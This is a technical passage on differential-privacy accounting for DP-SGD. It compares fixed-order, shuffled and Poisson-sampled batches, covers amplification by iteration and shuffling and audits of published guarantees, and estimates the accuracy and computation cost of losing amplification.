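| σ | μ, fixed order | μ, Poisson (approximation) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 4.87 | 0.98 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.41 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 0.17 | 9.4 |
| 3.16 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 9.7 |

At σ = 1, the fixed-order run has μ = 3.16, which is basically non-private by Dong and colleagues' standard, and ε = 17.9 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The Poisson run has μ of about 0.41 and ε = 1.6 at the same δ.

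A trainer usually chooses the privacy guarantee first and then calculates the noise it requires. For μ = 1, or ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the fixed-order run needs σ = √10 ≈ 3.16, while the approximation gives about 0.65 for Poisson sampling. The fixed-order run needs about five times as much noise, rather than ten times, because sampling is less effective when there is little noise. How much the extra noise reduces accuracy depends on the task.

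The figure of 0.65 is somewhat too low; the Poisson run needs a σ of about 0.7 to reach an ε of 4.4. The approximation treats the total evidence as normally distributed, but a few steps can contribute a great deal when the example is in the batch and the noise happens to point the same way as its gradient. The true distribution therefore has a longer tail, and at δ = 10⁻⁵ the tail determines ε. A closer calculation gives an ε of roughly 1.9 instead of 1.6 at σ = 1, and roughly 6 instead of 4.4 at σ = 0.65. With very little noise, the approximation instead overstates the privacy loss. At σ = 0.3 it gives μ ≈ 82, although the fixed-order run has only μ = 10.5.

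Bu and colleagues found the approximation very accurate in their own experiments. For one run on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with σ = 0.7 and 45 passes, it gave ε = 5.07, while Abadi and colleagues' accounting method gave 7.10. Bu and colleagues attribute the difference to the looseness of the older method, which does overstate ε. But only the older method gives a proven upper bound, so the smaller number isn't safe to publish.

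To report a guarantee, engineers use a numerical accountant, a program that computes the distribution of the privacy loss from one step, combines n copies of it and calculates δ from the tail. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) relies on such a calculation because DP-SGD with sampling has no closed formula. Fixed-order passes don't need a numerical accountant because the formula √k/σ is exact and converts exactly to ε and δ.

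### Three accounting errors

The same run at σ = 1 can produce very different numbers, depending on what someone enters into the calculation.

| What the calculation assumes | μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | σ it prescribes for μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Poisson samples (approximation) | 0.41 | 1.6 | 0.65 |
| One pass | 1 | 4.4 | 1 |
| Ten passes in a fixed order (correct) | 3.16 | 17.9 | 3.16 |
| Every example used at all 1,000 steps | 31.6 | about 630 | 31.6 |

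The last row comes from composing all n steps as if each one used a given example, which gives μ = √n/σ. This is a valid upper bound, but each example is used in only one of the 100 steps in a pass, so the bound overstates μ by a factor of √b. A trainer who relied on it would add ten times too much noise and might conclude that private training was impractical.

Counting the privacy loss of only one pass understates the loss of the whole run. Parallel composition applies within a pass, where the batches are disjoint, but not across passes, which reuse the same examples. Kairouz and colleagues made a similar mistake in the 2021 conference version of their paper, which analysed noise correlated across steps. The method adds noise to sums of gradients from many steps, and one theorem overlooked that an example used in several passes can contribute more than once to the same sum. They corrected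 the theorem and the experiments it affected. In long runs, their method then overtook amplified DP-SGD only at a larger ε than they had first reported.

Applying the sampling formula to fixed batches is the most harmful mistake. A trainer who wants μ = 1 and sets σ = 0.65 on this basis gets μ ≈ 4.9, or an ε of about 32. An observer with equal false-alarm and miss rates would then be wrong about 0.7% of the time, while the published guarantee implies 31%.

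### Releasing only the final model

The calculation so far assumes that the observer sees every noisy step. If the trainer keeps the intermediate models secret and releases only the last one, the noise from later steps can help hide earlier contributions. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) proved that it does under certain conditions, which don't require the order of the data to be random or secret.

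The loss has to be convex, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a single bowl, and smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate. If that rate is at most β and the learning rate η is at most 2/β, gradient steps are contractive, so two models that take a gradient step on the same data end up no further apart than they started.

Suppose training uses an example once, with m steps left to run, including that one. Run the training twice with the same noise, once with the example and once with a blank. The two models are identical until that step, which moves them apart by at most ηζ/B. No later step can widen the gap, and each of the m steps adds fresh noise with standard deviation ησζ/B. The proof closes the gap in m equal parts and lets the noise of each step hide one part. Each part costs 1/(mσ), and the squares add up to

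μ² = m · 1/(mσ)² = 1/(mσ²), so μ = 1/(σ√m).

In a single pass of 100 steps with σ = 1, μ is 0.1 for examples in the first batch and 1 for those in the last. The guarantee for the whole dataset is still μ = 1, because it must cover the worst-protected example. Feldman, Mironov and colleagues propose improving this guarantee by stopping at a random step or by using public data for the last steps. With m public examples, the second method reduces the error from the noise by a factor of √m.

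Repeated passes gain much more. An example in the last batch of each pass has b steps in which the noise can hide one use before the next one comes. Each of its first k − 1 uses therefore adds only 1/(bσ²) to μ², and only the final use adds the full 1/σ². The total is

μ = √(1 + (k − 1)/b)/σ.

For the worked example, this gives μ = √1.09/σ ≈ 1.04/σ, compared with 3.16/σ when the observer sees every step. Ten passes therefore lose hardly more privacy than one. At σ = 1, μ is still about two and a half times that of the Poisson run, but the batches don't have to be chosen at random.

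Bok, Su and Altschuler (2024), in *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy*, proved bounds of this kind for fixed-order passes directly in terms of μ-GDP. Earlier proofs used Rényi differential privacy, a related measure that loses some precision when converted to ε and δ. Bok and colleagues also treat strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Each step then shrinks the gap between the two models by a factor c < 1, and

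μ = (1/σ) · √(1 + c^{2b−2} · (1 − c²)/(1 − c^b)² · (1 − c^{b(k−1)})/(1 + c^{b(k−1)})).

As k grows, the last fraction approaches 1, so μ approaches a finite limit. With c = 0.99, b = 100 and k = 10, μ is about 1.003/σ. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, μ keeps growing slowly with k unless the trainer confines the model to a bounded region.

Bok and colleagues tested their result on regularised logistic regression, a simple strongly convex model, trained on MNIST in a fixed order. The table compares their values of ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ with those from the √k rule.

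| Passes | ε, every step visible | ε, final model only | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.51 | 4.34 | 90.1% |
| 100 | 49.88 | 5.60 | 90.9% |
| 200 | 83.83 | 7.58 | 91.4% |

The entries in each row are for the same run with the same noise, so the improvement comes entirely from hiding the intermediate models. It disappears if the trainer publishes checkpoints, or if a federated server sends each intermediate model to phones that an attacker might control.

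### Why deep networks don't get the same benefit

The loss of a neural network is not convex, so two almost identical models on either side of a ridge in the loss can move apart during training. If each step can widen the gap by 1%, 100 steps can widen it by a factor of 2.7 and 1,000 steps by a factor of about 21,000. Noise added later may then fail to hide the effect of an example used early in training.

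The convex proofs also assume that gradients have a known maximum length without clipping, as they do for some simple models. Kong and Ribero point out that once the program clips gradients, it is no longer clear that a step is contractive.

Annamalai shows that no theorem can fill this gap for all losses. The proof constructs a non-convex loss whose gradient computes the observer's best statistical test at every step and stores the running total in the model's parameters. The final model then reveals exactly as much as all the intermediate models together. Nobody would train with such a loss, but DP-SGD's guarantee is supposed to hold for any loss, so a better general bound would have to cover this one too.

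Experiments with ordinary losses give less clear results. Annamalai cites two audits of models trained without sampling, the case closest to fixed-order passes, in which the final model leaked almost as much as the theory allows. When training used sampling, audits of the final model have usually found less leakage than the bound allows. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) concludes that hiding the intermediate models gives no benefit when batches are large relative to the noise. Hiding them may help when batches are small, but an example's privacy loss then levels off above zero, whereas in the convex case it keeps shrinking as training continues.

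When the training loss is non-convex, the privacy loss can still stop growing if training always projects the model back into a bounded region, which Annamalai's construction does not do. *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (Asoodeh and Diaz, 2023) proves this for random batches. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) proves it for cyclic batches as well, and replaces smoothness with a weaker condition on how abruptly the gradient can change. Without convexity, however, the privacy loss takes longer to level off and does so at a higher value.

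Such bounds work because two models in a bounded region can't be further apart than its diameter, so the noise in the last step partly hides any difference between them. Kong and Ribero's bound for this case doesn't depend on the number of passes, but in practice the region may have to be tiny for such bounds to help. With η = 0.1, ζ = 1, B = 1,000 and σ = 1, one update has noise of only 0.0001 in each coordinate. For the bound to beat the √k rule after ten passes, the region's diameter would have to be below about 0.0004, while a single step can move the model by 0.1.

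Kong and Ribero also have bounds for models without such a restriction. If the loss is nearly convex and no gradient ever needs clipping, their bound for the worked example is about half that of the √k rule. With clipping, as in the usual form of DP-SGD, their bound is more than 2√(k + 2)/σ under replace-one adjacency, which is slightly worse than the 2√k/σ from simple composition.

*Mixing Times and Privacy Analysis for the Projected Langevin Algorithm* (2025) extends the method by relaxing the smoothness condition, but keeps convexity. Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Privacy–Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy*, apply Bok and colleagues' technique to devices that pass a model from one to another without a central server, where several local steps stay hidden between handovers. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed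 Objectives* (2026) still lists contractive updates, or smoothness with strong convexity, among the assumptions of the two main approaches. For a deep network trained with clipping in a fixed order, √k/σ remains the guarantee to report, even if nobody outside sees an intermediate model.

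## Why shuffled batches cannot be accounted for as Poisson samples

Shuffled training lies between fixed-order passes and Poisson sampling, both of which have exact accounting. Making k passes in a fixed order gives μ = √k/σ. Shuffling the data first can't weaken that guarantee, so the same bound is valid for shuffled training. Poisson sampling usually has a much smaller ε at the same noise. Many papers train on shuffled batches but report the Poisson value, which assumes that the two methods protect an example about equally well. At the noise levels people use, the true ε can be several times the reported one.

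### A common substitution

*How to DP-fy ML* calls the practice of treating shuffled batches as Poisson samples "common, though inaccurate". Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, still describe it as common. They write that practitioners usually enter B/N as the sampling probability and the number of shuffled steps as n, then report the result. They call this result a heuristic bound because the theorem behind it doesn't cover shuffled batches.

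Software makes it easy to shuffle batches but account for them as Poisson samples. *How Private is DP-SGD?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024), the first version of *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, reports that most implementations shuffle in some form. Opacus is a rare exception. Google's TensorFlow Privacy library at least includes a reminder about the Poisson assumption in its privacy statement.

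Some well-known models have guarantees of this kind. In 2022, De, Berrada and colleagues trained image classifiers that set accuracy records for private training, and they acknowledge that they shuffled the data but used Poisson accounting. The language models in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* are another example, since the paper's code also shuffles the data.

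### How the other examples reveal the target's batch

A shuffled batch has a fixed size, so including the target example leaves out another, and an observer who knows the other examples can notice that one is missing.

Chua and colleagues turned this into a lower bound on ε for one shuffled pass. Their dataset D has N − 1 examples with gradient −1 and a target with gradient +1. D′ replaces the target with a blank, whose gradient is 0. A batch of B examples without the target sums to −B. The target's batch has B − 1 other examples, so it sums to −B + 2 if the target is real and to −B + 1 if it is blank. With B = 1,000, the sum before noise is −1,000 at every step except one, where it is −998 or −999.

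Adding B to every output removes the part that the observer already knows. The b outputs of the pass then follow one of two distributions:

P = (1/b) · Σₜ N(2eₜ, σ²I) with the target,

Q = (1/b) · Σₜ N(eₜ, σ²I) with the blank.

Here eₜ is a list of b numbers with a 1 in position t and zeros elsewhere, and the sum runs over the b batches that the target could be in. Under P, one randomly placed output is centred on 2 and the others on 0. Under Q, one output, also randomly placed, is centred on 1 and the others on 0. In the worst case for Poisson sampling, by contrast, all the other examples have gradient 0. Each output then comes from (1 − p)·N(0, σ²) + p·N(1, σ²) if the dataset contains the target, and from N(0, σ²) if it contains the blank instead, so the outputs don't depend on which batches the blank is in.

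To separate P from Q, the observer looks at the largest of the b outputs and guesses that the target is real if it exceeds a cutoff C. The probabilities of exceeding the cutoff are

P(max > C) = 1 − Φ((C − 2)/σ) · Φ(C/σ)^(b−1),

Q(max > C) = 1 − Φ((C − 1)/σ) · Φ(C/σ)^(b−1).

Differential privacy requires δ to be at least P(max > C) − e^ε · Q(max > C) for every C. With σ = 0.4, b = 10,000 steps and C = 2.18, the largest output exceeds C 32.65% of the time if the target is real and 0.184% if it is blank. For ε = 4, δ is therefore at least 0.3265 − 54.6 × 0.00184 ≈ 0.226. Poisson accounting gives a δ of at most 0.0000118 for the same noise and number of steps, which is about 19,000 times smaller.

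The next table compares these bounds with the exact values for one pass in a fixed order, where μ = 1/0.4 = 2.5.

| One pass with σ = 0.4 | Poisson | Shuffled | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ at ε = 4, 10,000 steps | at most 0.0000118 | at least 0.226 | 0.244 |
| ε at δ = 10⁻⁶, 100,000 steps | at most 3 | at least 14.45 | 14.45 |

In the second row, the lower bound for shuffling equals the fixed-order value to two decimals. Since shuffling can't be worse than a fixed order, its true ε must be about 14.45, so shuffling 100,000 batches improves privacy by practically nothing. At δ = 10⁻⁶, only very rare outputs matter, and the best cutoff is about 3.8. A batch without the target would need noise of more than nine standard deviations to reach that cutoff. This essentially never happens, even among 100,000 batches, so the other batches don't mask the one that contains the target.

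More noise changes this. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* simulated the noisy batch sums for the same two datasets up to a billion times and measured how well the best statistical test could tell the datasets apart. The table below gives ε for one pass of 100 steps at δ = 10⁻⁵. The last column again comes from μ = 1/σ.

| σ | Poisson | Shuffled, measured | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.49 | at least 8.96 | 10.0 |
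| 1 | 0.73 | at least 4.01 | 4.38 |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | at least 1.44 | 2.75 |

At σ = 1.5, the measured value is about half the fixed-order one, and with 1,000 steps instead of 100 it falls to 0.34. Shuffling can therefore hide an example well with plenty of noise and many batches. But in every row of the table, Poisson accounting gives a smaller ε than the simulations prove.

Without clipping, the other examples could have gradients of −L for a very large L. The batch missing one of them would then stand out at any noise level, and shuffling would provide no amplification. Chua and colleagues conjecture that gradients exactly opposite to the target's are the worst case that clipping allows, but they don't prove it. If the conjecture is false, some other dataset leaks more than these bounds show.

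Poisson accounting can also be too pessimistic for shuffled batches. Chua and colleagues prove that for any σ and any number of steps, Poisson sampling has a larger δ than a fixed order once ε is high enough. In a fixed order, an example enters exactly one batch per pass, while Poisson sampling can draw it several times. Repeated draws are unlikely, but they dominate the comparison when ε is very large. The Poisson value is then safe to report for a shuffled run, but ε is too large to guarantee much privacy.

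### Several passes

In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua and colleagues built a large-scale Poisson sampler and extended the lower bound to k passes. The bound depends on whether the program shuffles the data once or before every pass.

If a training run shuffles the data only once, the target is in the same position in every pass, so averaging the k outputs at each position works as it does for a fixed order. The two formulas for P and Q still hold, with σ/√k in place of σ. In the worked example from the previous section, with σ = 1, b = 100 steps per pass and k = 10 passes, the averaged noise has a standard deviation of 0.316, and the lower bound at δ = 10⁻⁵ is ε = 17.9. That is also the exact value for a fixed order, so the single shuffle has no measurable effect. Poisson sampling would give an ε of roughly 1.9.

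If the program shuffles before every pass, the target example can land in a different batch each time, so averaging across passes no longer works. The passes have independent permutations and independent noise, so the run's privacy loss is at least that of k independent draws from P or from Q. No single cutoff captures the evidence from all the draws. Chua and colleagues therefore record only the largest output of each pass, sort it into one of many narrow bins, and use a numerical accountant to combine k copies of the resulting pair of histograms. Discarding the other outputs cannot make the two datasets easier to tell apart, so the result is still a valid lower bound.

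They calculated the noise for a model that predicts clicks on online ads, with ε = 5, δ = 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, one or five passes, and batches of 1,024 to 262,144 examples. Even under this optimistic bound, shuffling needs significantly more noise than Poisson sampling. At very large ε, Poisson sampling needs more noise than shuffling, as the single-pass theorem predicts.

### What the theorems on shuffling prove

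A lower bound can refute a claimed ε, but a trainer needs an upper bound to justify one. Theorems on amplification by shuffling provide upper bounds, but mainly for a different setting, in which each person adds noise to their own report and a trusted service then shuffles the reports so that nobody knows who sent which.

Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020), in *Hiding Among the Clones*, consider N records in a random order. At each step, an algorithm processes one record with a guarantee of ε₀, and it may take all earlier outputs into account, as gradient descent does. If

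ε₀ ≤ log(N/(16 log(2/δ))),

the whole pass is (ε, δ)-differentially private under replace-one adjacency, with

ε ≤ log(1 + (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) · (8√(e^ε₀ · log(4/δ)/N) + 8e^ε₀/N)).

For N = 100,000, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε₀ = 1, the result is ε ≈ 0.073, so shuffling reduces ε by a factor of about 14. No theorem this general can improve on that result by more than a constant factor.

The proof compares two datasets that differ in one record, which is x in the first and y in the second. If every step is ε₀-private, the output for any other record can't be very different from the output for x or for y. The analysis can therefore treat each other record as if, with probability e^(−ε₀), it produces a "clone", which is an output drawn from the distribution for x or the one for y with equal chances. After shuffling, the observer learns at most how many outputs of each type there are, and has to decide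 whether the one extra output came from x or from y. With ε₀ = 1 and 100,000 records, there are about 37,000 clones, and the random variation in how they split between the two types easily masks one more.

The number of clones falls exponentially with ε₀, which makes the theorem a poor fit for DP-SGD. A step with Gaussian noise satisfies an ε₀ guarantee only with some δ₀ above zero. Feldman and colleagues allow for this, but the total δ then grows by more than Nδ₀, so with 100,000 records δ₀ has to be around 10⁻¹². At σ = 0.4 and that δ₀, a step that is known to use the example has an ε₀ of about 20, even under the more lenient zero-out adjacency. The theorem's condition allows an ε₀ of at most about 6.1. With an ε₀ of 20, the expected number of clones among 100,000 records is about 0.0002.

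Feldman and colleagues note that the theorem extends to batches if each batch counts as one record, but this leaves only b records to shuffle. In the worked example b is 100, and at δ = 10⁻⁵ the theorem's condition can't hold for any positive ε₀ with fewer than 196 records. ε₀ must also cover replacing a whole batch, because the output of any other batch must be able to serve as a clone. Replacing a batch can move the gradient sum B times as far as replacing one example, so the same ε₀ requires B times as much noise.

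A sharper proof could improve the constants, but Feldman and colleagues give numerical evidence that amplification does vanish when there are too few clones for the chosen δ. Repeated passes worsen their bound by a further factor of √log(1/δ). Chua and colleagues converted the theorem into noise levels for their ad-click task and found that it was often no better than the fixed-order formula. In 2024, they described finding a tight upper bound for shuffled DP-SGD as an open problem.

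### Audits of shuffled training

The lower bounds above use artificial datasets in which all examples but one are identical. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* tested whether the gap also appears in real training. As in the tests of shuffle buffers, an attacker had to tell runs with the target from runs without it. If, with 95% confidence, the attacker's false-alarm rate is at most α and its miss rate is at most β, then ε is at least log((1 − β − δ)/α) with the same confidence.

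The audit covered three threat models. All three attackers see the noisy gradient at every step and choose the gradient of the target.

- The "natural" attacker controls nothing else.
- The "partially informed" attacker also sets the gradient of one other example in each batch that doesn't contain the target, and points it in the opposite direction to the target's.
- The "worst-case" attacker sets every gradient in the dataset, which reproduces the construction of Chua and colleagues.

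The main experiments trained a small image network on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST pictures of shirts and trousers, and another small network on 10,000 Purchase-100 shopping records. Each result is based on a million observations. With batches of 100 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the partially informed attacker measured these values.

| ε under Poisson accounting | Fashion-MNIST, measured | Purchase-100, measured |
|---|---|---|
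| 1 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| 2 | 4.66 | 4.48 |
| 4 | 5.78 | 5.55 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the worst-case attacker did only slightly better, measuring 4.06, 5.18 and 6.43. Altering one example per batch is therefore almost as useful to an attacker as controlling the whole dataset. With batches of 1,000, the partially informed attacker measured only 0.96 at a nominal ε of 1. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* attributes such weak results partly to the gradients of the ordinary examples, which obscure the signal in large batches, and suggests that more runs might reveal larger gaps.

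The natural attacker never measured more leakage than the Poisson value. Without an opposing gradient in the other batches, it can't tell which batch contains the target, the information that separates shuffling from Poisson sampling. An ordinary attacker may well be in this position, but the guarantee must also cover datasets in which other contributors' records oppose the target's.

The audit also simulated the worst case at 101 parameter settings from the two published projects on image classifiers and language models. In two thirds of these settings, the measured ε was substantially above the Poisson value. The table shows the setting with the largest ratio for each dataset, with δ = 10⁻⁵ for the measured values. The last column is the ε that √k/σ guarantees at the same δ.

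| Dataset | σ | Passes | ε under Poisson accounting | Measured, at least | Fixed order, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 3.00 | 168 | 6.24 | 6.39 | 27 |
| Places-365 (images) | 1.00 | 509 | 7.53 | 13.54 | 350 |
| SST-2 (text) | 0.79 | 10 | 3.00 | 9.80 | 24 |
| QNLI (text) | 0.87 | 30 | 3.00 | 10.60 | 46 |
| Persona-Chat (text) | 0.82 | 30 | 2.99 | 11.08 | 50 |
| MNLI (text) | 0.73 | 50 | 3.00 | 12.73 | 87 |

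These simulations show that the training procedure lacks the stated guarantee. They used the noise and batch settings of the published models, but not the models themselves, so they don't show that anyone could extract records from those models. The true ε for each setting lies between the last two columns, which are often far apart. For Places-365, ε could be anywhere from 14 to 300.

An audit result above the claimed ε disproves the claim, up to the stated confidence, but a lower result doesn't confirm it, because a better attacker, a different dataset or more runs might give a higher number. The number of runs by itself limits how large an ε an audit can establish. In the simulations at σ = 0.5, a billion observations yielded an ε of 8.96, although the cutoff formula proves that the true value is about 10. Training real models takes far more computation than running these simulations.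 For a larger network on CIFAR-10 with a nominal ε of 1, a thousand trained models were too few to detect any violation, and ten thousand were just enough.

The August 2026 paper by Modi and colleagues shows how far an audit result can fall below the proven ε. They propose a filter that periodically drops the examples with the most unusual gradients during training. To audit it, they plant a blank image in the training data and try to detect the image's presence from the finished model. On MNIST with Poisson sampling, the audit measured an ε of 3.71 without the filter and 0 with it, while the proven ε was 10 in both cases. The filter had removed the kind of example that the audit relied on, so the result doesn't rule out an attack with a less conspicuous example.

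Modi and colleagues repeated this experiment with shuffled batches and again measured a lower ε with the filter than without it. The comparison tests whether the filter works under both sampling schemes. It does not support Poisson accounting for shuffled data, because the attacker sees only the final model and controls no gradients in the other batches, which makes it even weaker than the natural attacker. Most of their audits also use 200 models with the planted image and 200 without, so the largest finite estimate, before any allowance for chance, is log 200 ≈ 5.3, which is too low to reveal most of the values in the table above.

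### Fixed-size samples need their own accounting too

A pipeline can draw a fresh random batch at every step, without shuffling, and still report the wrong ε. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) compares Poisson sampling with drawing exactly B examples at each step. Both schemes sample independently at each step with the same sampling probability p, and people often treat them as interchangeable.

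The fixed batch size again causes the difference. In the worst case for Poisson sampling, all the other gradients are 0, and drawing the target moves the sum by 1. In the worst case for fixed-size batches, all the other gradients are −1, and drawing the target replaces one of them, so the sum moves from −B to −B + 2. Lebeda and colleagues prove that these are the worst cases for adding and for removing an example. Fixed-size sampling therefore needs exactly twice the noise of Poisson sampling for the same guarantee.

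Halving the noise can increase ε by much more than a factor of two. In the simulation table, one Poisson pass of 100 steps has ε = 0.73 at σ = 1 and 6.49 at σ = 0.5. Fixed-size sampling at σ = 1 is equivalent to Poisson sampling at σ = 0.5, so its ε is 6.49, about nine times the value that Poisson accounting gives at σ = 1. Lebeda and colleagues find realistic training settings in which ε is about 1 for Poisson sampling and above 10 for fixed-size sampling. The difference is smaller when σ is large, since ε is then roughly proportional to 1/σ.

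Replace-one adjacency is the more natural choice for batches of fixed size, but it has a subtler problem. Many accountants find the worst pair of datasets for one step and assume that it remains the worst over many steps. Lebeda and colleagues give a counterexample with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak than Gaussian noise. Under replace-one adjacency, the worst pair can also depend on ε. They built an accountant for Gaussian noise that avoids the assumption, but it was not generally tighter than the older method based on Rényi differential privacy. Unlike a shuffled pass, fixed-size sampling has valid upper bounds that are tighter because of the randomness, provided that the accountant is written for it.

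### Reading a published ε

Suppose a paper reports ε = 3 for a text classifier trained with σ = 0.79 for ten passes of 117 steps each, like the SST-2 setting above. A reader can check four things to judge how far to trust that ε.

The data loader code is the best place to find out which sampler ran. A loader that shuffles the data and uses a constant batch size is not a Poisson sampler, even if a comment in the code describes it as sampling.

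The next thing to check is which sampler the accountant analysed, usually a Poisson one. If it differs from the sampler used in training, the reader can use √k/σ instead, which here is √10/0.79 ≈ 4.0, or an ε of about 24 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If the paper doesn't report σ, the reader can recover it by running a Poisson accountant backwards from the published ε, δ, p and n.

The value of ε also depends on the definition of adjacency. The figure of 24 assumes that a blank replaces the example. Under replace-one adjacency, where another example replaces it, μ doubles to 8 and ε rises to about 65 for the same training run.

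The reader also needs to know the number of passes and whether the program reshuffled between them. Papers often give only the total number of steps, in which case k is nB/N, rounded up. If this classifier's data were shuffled only once, its ε is 24, because the lower bound and the fixed-order bound are equal. If the program reshuffled before every pass, the audit's lower bound on ε is 9.8, but 24 is still the smallest value that the trainer can prove with the formulas above.

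## What the loss costs in accuracy and computation

A model's accuracy depends on the noise in the average gradient of each batch. With a clipping norm of 1 and batch size B, that noise has standard deviation σ/B in every coordinate. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, call σ/B the noise-batch ratio and consider it a better guide to a model's performance than σ. Without amplification, the ratio is higher for the same privacy guarantee. A trainer can then accept a less accurate model, pay for larger batches or collect more data.

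### Noise per batch

In n steps, training uses each example k = nB/N times. Fixed-order passes need σ = √k/μ for a guarantee of μ, so the noise-batch ratio is

σ/B = √(nB/N)/(μB) = √(n/(NB))/μ.

If the batch size quadruples and n stays the same, k quadruples and σ doubles. But the average now covers four times as many gradients, so the ratio halves. Halving the noise therefore takes four times the computation.

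For Poisson sampling with large σ, μ is about p√n/σ. Substituting p = B/N gives σ ≈ B√n/(Nμ), and so

σ/B ≈ √n/(Nμ).

The batch size cancels out, so the average over a small random batch has the same noise as the average over the whole dataset but takes a fraction of the computation. The two formulas are equal at B = N, where sampling gives no privacy amplification.

The next table applies this to the earlier example with N = 100,000 and n = 1,000, for a guarantee of μ = 1. The Poisson values are approximate, and the ratios are in thousandths.

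| B | Passes | σ, fixed order | σ/B, fixed order | σ, Poisson | σ/B, Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.36 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 14.1 | 0.7 | 6.4 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 0.32 | 31.6 | 0.32 |

A fixed-order run needs batches of about 20,000, which take 20 times the computation, to match a run with random batches of 1,000. To match random batches of 4,000, it needs nearly the whole dataset at every step.

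More data also lowers the ratio, but less so without amplification. With n and B unchanged, quadrupling the number of examples halves the ratio with a fixed order and quarters it with Poisson sampling.

The fixed-order formula applies only if training makes at least one complete pass over the data. If nB is smaller than N, the run uses no example twice, so σ = 1/μ for any batch size and the ratio is 1/(μB). Doubling the batch size halves this ratio, up to the batch size at which the run uses all the data once.

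### Why the price is higher at small ε

Pillutla and colleagues calculated how batch size affects the largest error at any step in the running total of the average gradients. They considered 2,048 steps on a dataset of about 4,100 examples, with batches ranging from one example to the full dataset. They calculated only the noise and did not train a model, but the running total determines the model's final parameters.

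Larger batches substantially reduced the error for both independent and correlated noise, with or without amplification. At ε = 10, correlated noise alone provided most of the available improvement. At ε = 1, amplification reduced the error significantly further when batches were small.

Losing amplification matters most when ε is small, because sampling helps most at the high noise levels that a strict guarantee requires. In the example with ten passes of 100 steps, a fixed-order run needs about eight times as much noise as a Poisson run at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, but only about three times as much at ε = 10.

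Full batches are rarely worth the extra computation. Pillutla and colleagues point out that, even without amplification, a batch of 256 had nearly the same error as the full dataset with a sixteenth of the computation. This can only apply to correlated noise, because the formula above shows that independent noise with a fixed data order is four times its full-batch level when B = 256.

### Image classifiers in 2021

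In 2021, Kairouz and colleagues measured the effect of losing amplification on trained models. They compared ordinary DP-SGD, with and without amplification, with their own method, DP-FTRL, which needs no amplification because the noise it adds at each step partly cancels the noise from earlier steps. Three of their four tasks were image classification with small convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes) and EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits). The fourth was predicting the next word in posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, where the privacy guarantee covered everything a user had written.

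| Task | Batch size | Steps | Passes | Passes with a batch four times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 250 | 1,200 | 5 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 500 | 5 | 20 |
| EMNIST | 500 | 6,975 | 5 | 20 |
| StackOverflow | 100 users | 1,600 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

On all three image tasks, unamplified DP-SGD at the highest ε tested, where the privacy guarantee is weakest, was less accurate than amplified DP-SGD at the lowest. On CIFAR-10, Pillutla and colleagues put the gap between the two methods at around 10 percentage points near ε = 7.

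The noise-batch ratio explains much of this gap. At ε = 7 and δ = 10⁻⁵, five fixed-order passes need σ ≈ 1.5, so each coordinate of the average gradient has noise of 0.003. The CIFAR-10 network has about 550,000 parameters, so the whole noise vector has a length of about 0.003 × √550,000 ≈ 2.2, while the average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1. Poisson sampling reduces the length of the noise vector to roughly 0.9.

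Quadrupling the batch size quadruples the computation and shortens the unamplified noise vector from 2.2 to 1.1, which is still longer than with sampling. On the image tasks in the experiments, unamplified DP-SGD with these larger batches still performed substantially worse than the amplified baseline.

DP-FTRL did much better. It was more accurate than amplified DP-SGD at the larger values of ε when both used the same amount of computation. With four times the computation, it almost always matched or beat amplified DP-SGD, including at the smallest ε on CIFAR-10.

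Amplification helped more when training ran longer. DP-FTRL overtook amplified DP-SGD only at an ε of about 14 to 18, depending on the variant, with 100 passes on CIFAR-10, and at an ε of about 5 with 50 passes on EMNIST. It beat unamplified DP-SGD throughout.

These results are five years old, and the networks were small even then. Pillutla and colleagues note that larger models, much larger batches and data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image) now give significantly higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same ε. The experiments are therefore more useful for comparing the methods than for predicting a current model's accuracy.

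### Next-word prediction with 342,477 users

On StackOverflow, losing amplification reduced accuracy less. Unamplified DP-SGD never matched the amplified baseline with 100 users per step, but with 400 it came close, and it beat the baseline at larger values of ε.

Training for 1,600 steps with 100 users per step involves fewer than half of the 342,477 users, and nobody takes part twice. At ε ≈ 7.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the amplified run had σ = 0.4. Without amplification, using each user at most once needs σ ≈ 0.69, only 1.7 times as much. At ε ≈ 1.6, σ is 0.7 with amplification and 2.7 without it, almost four times as much.

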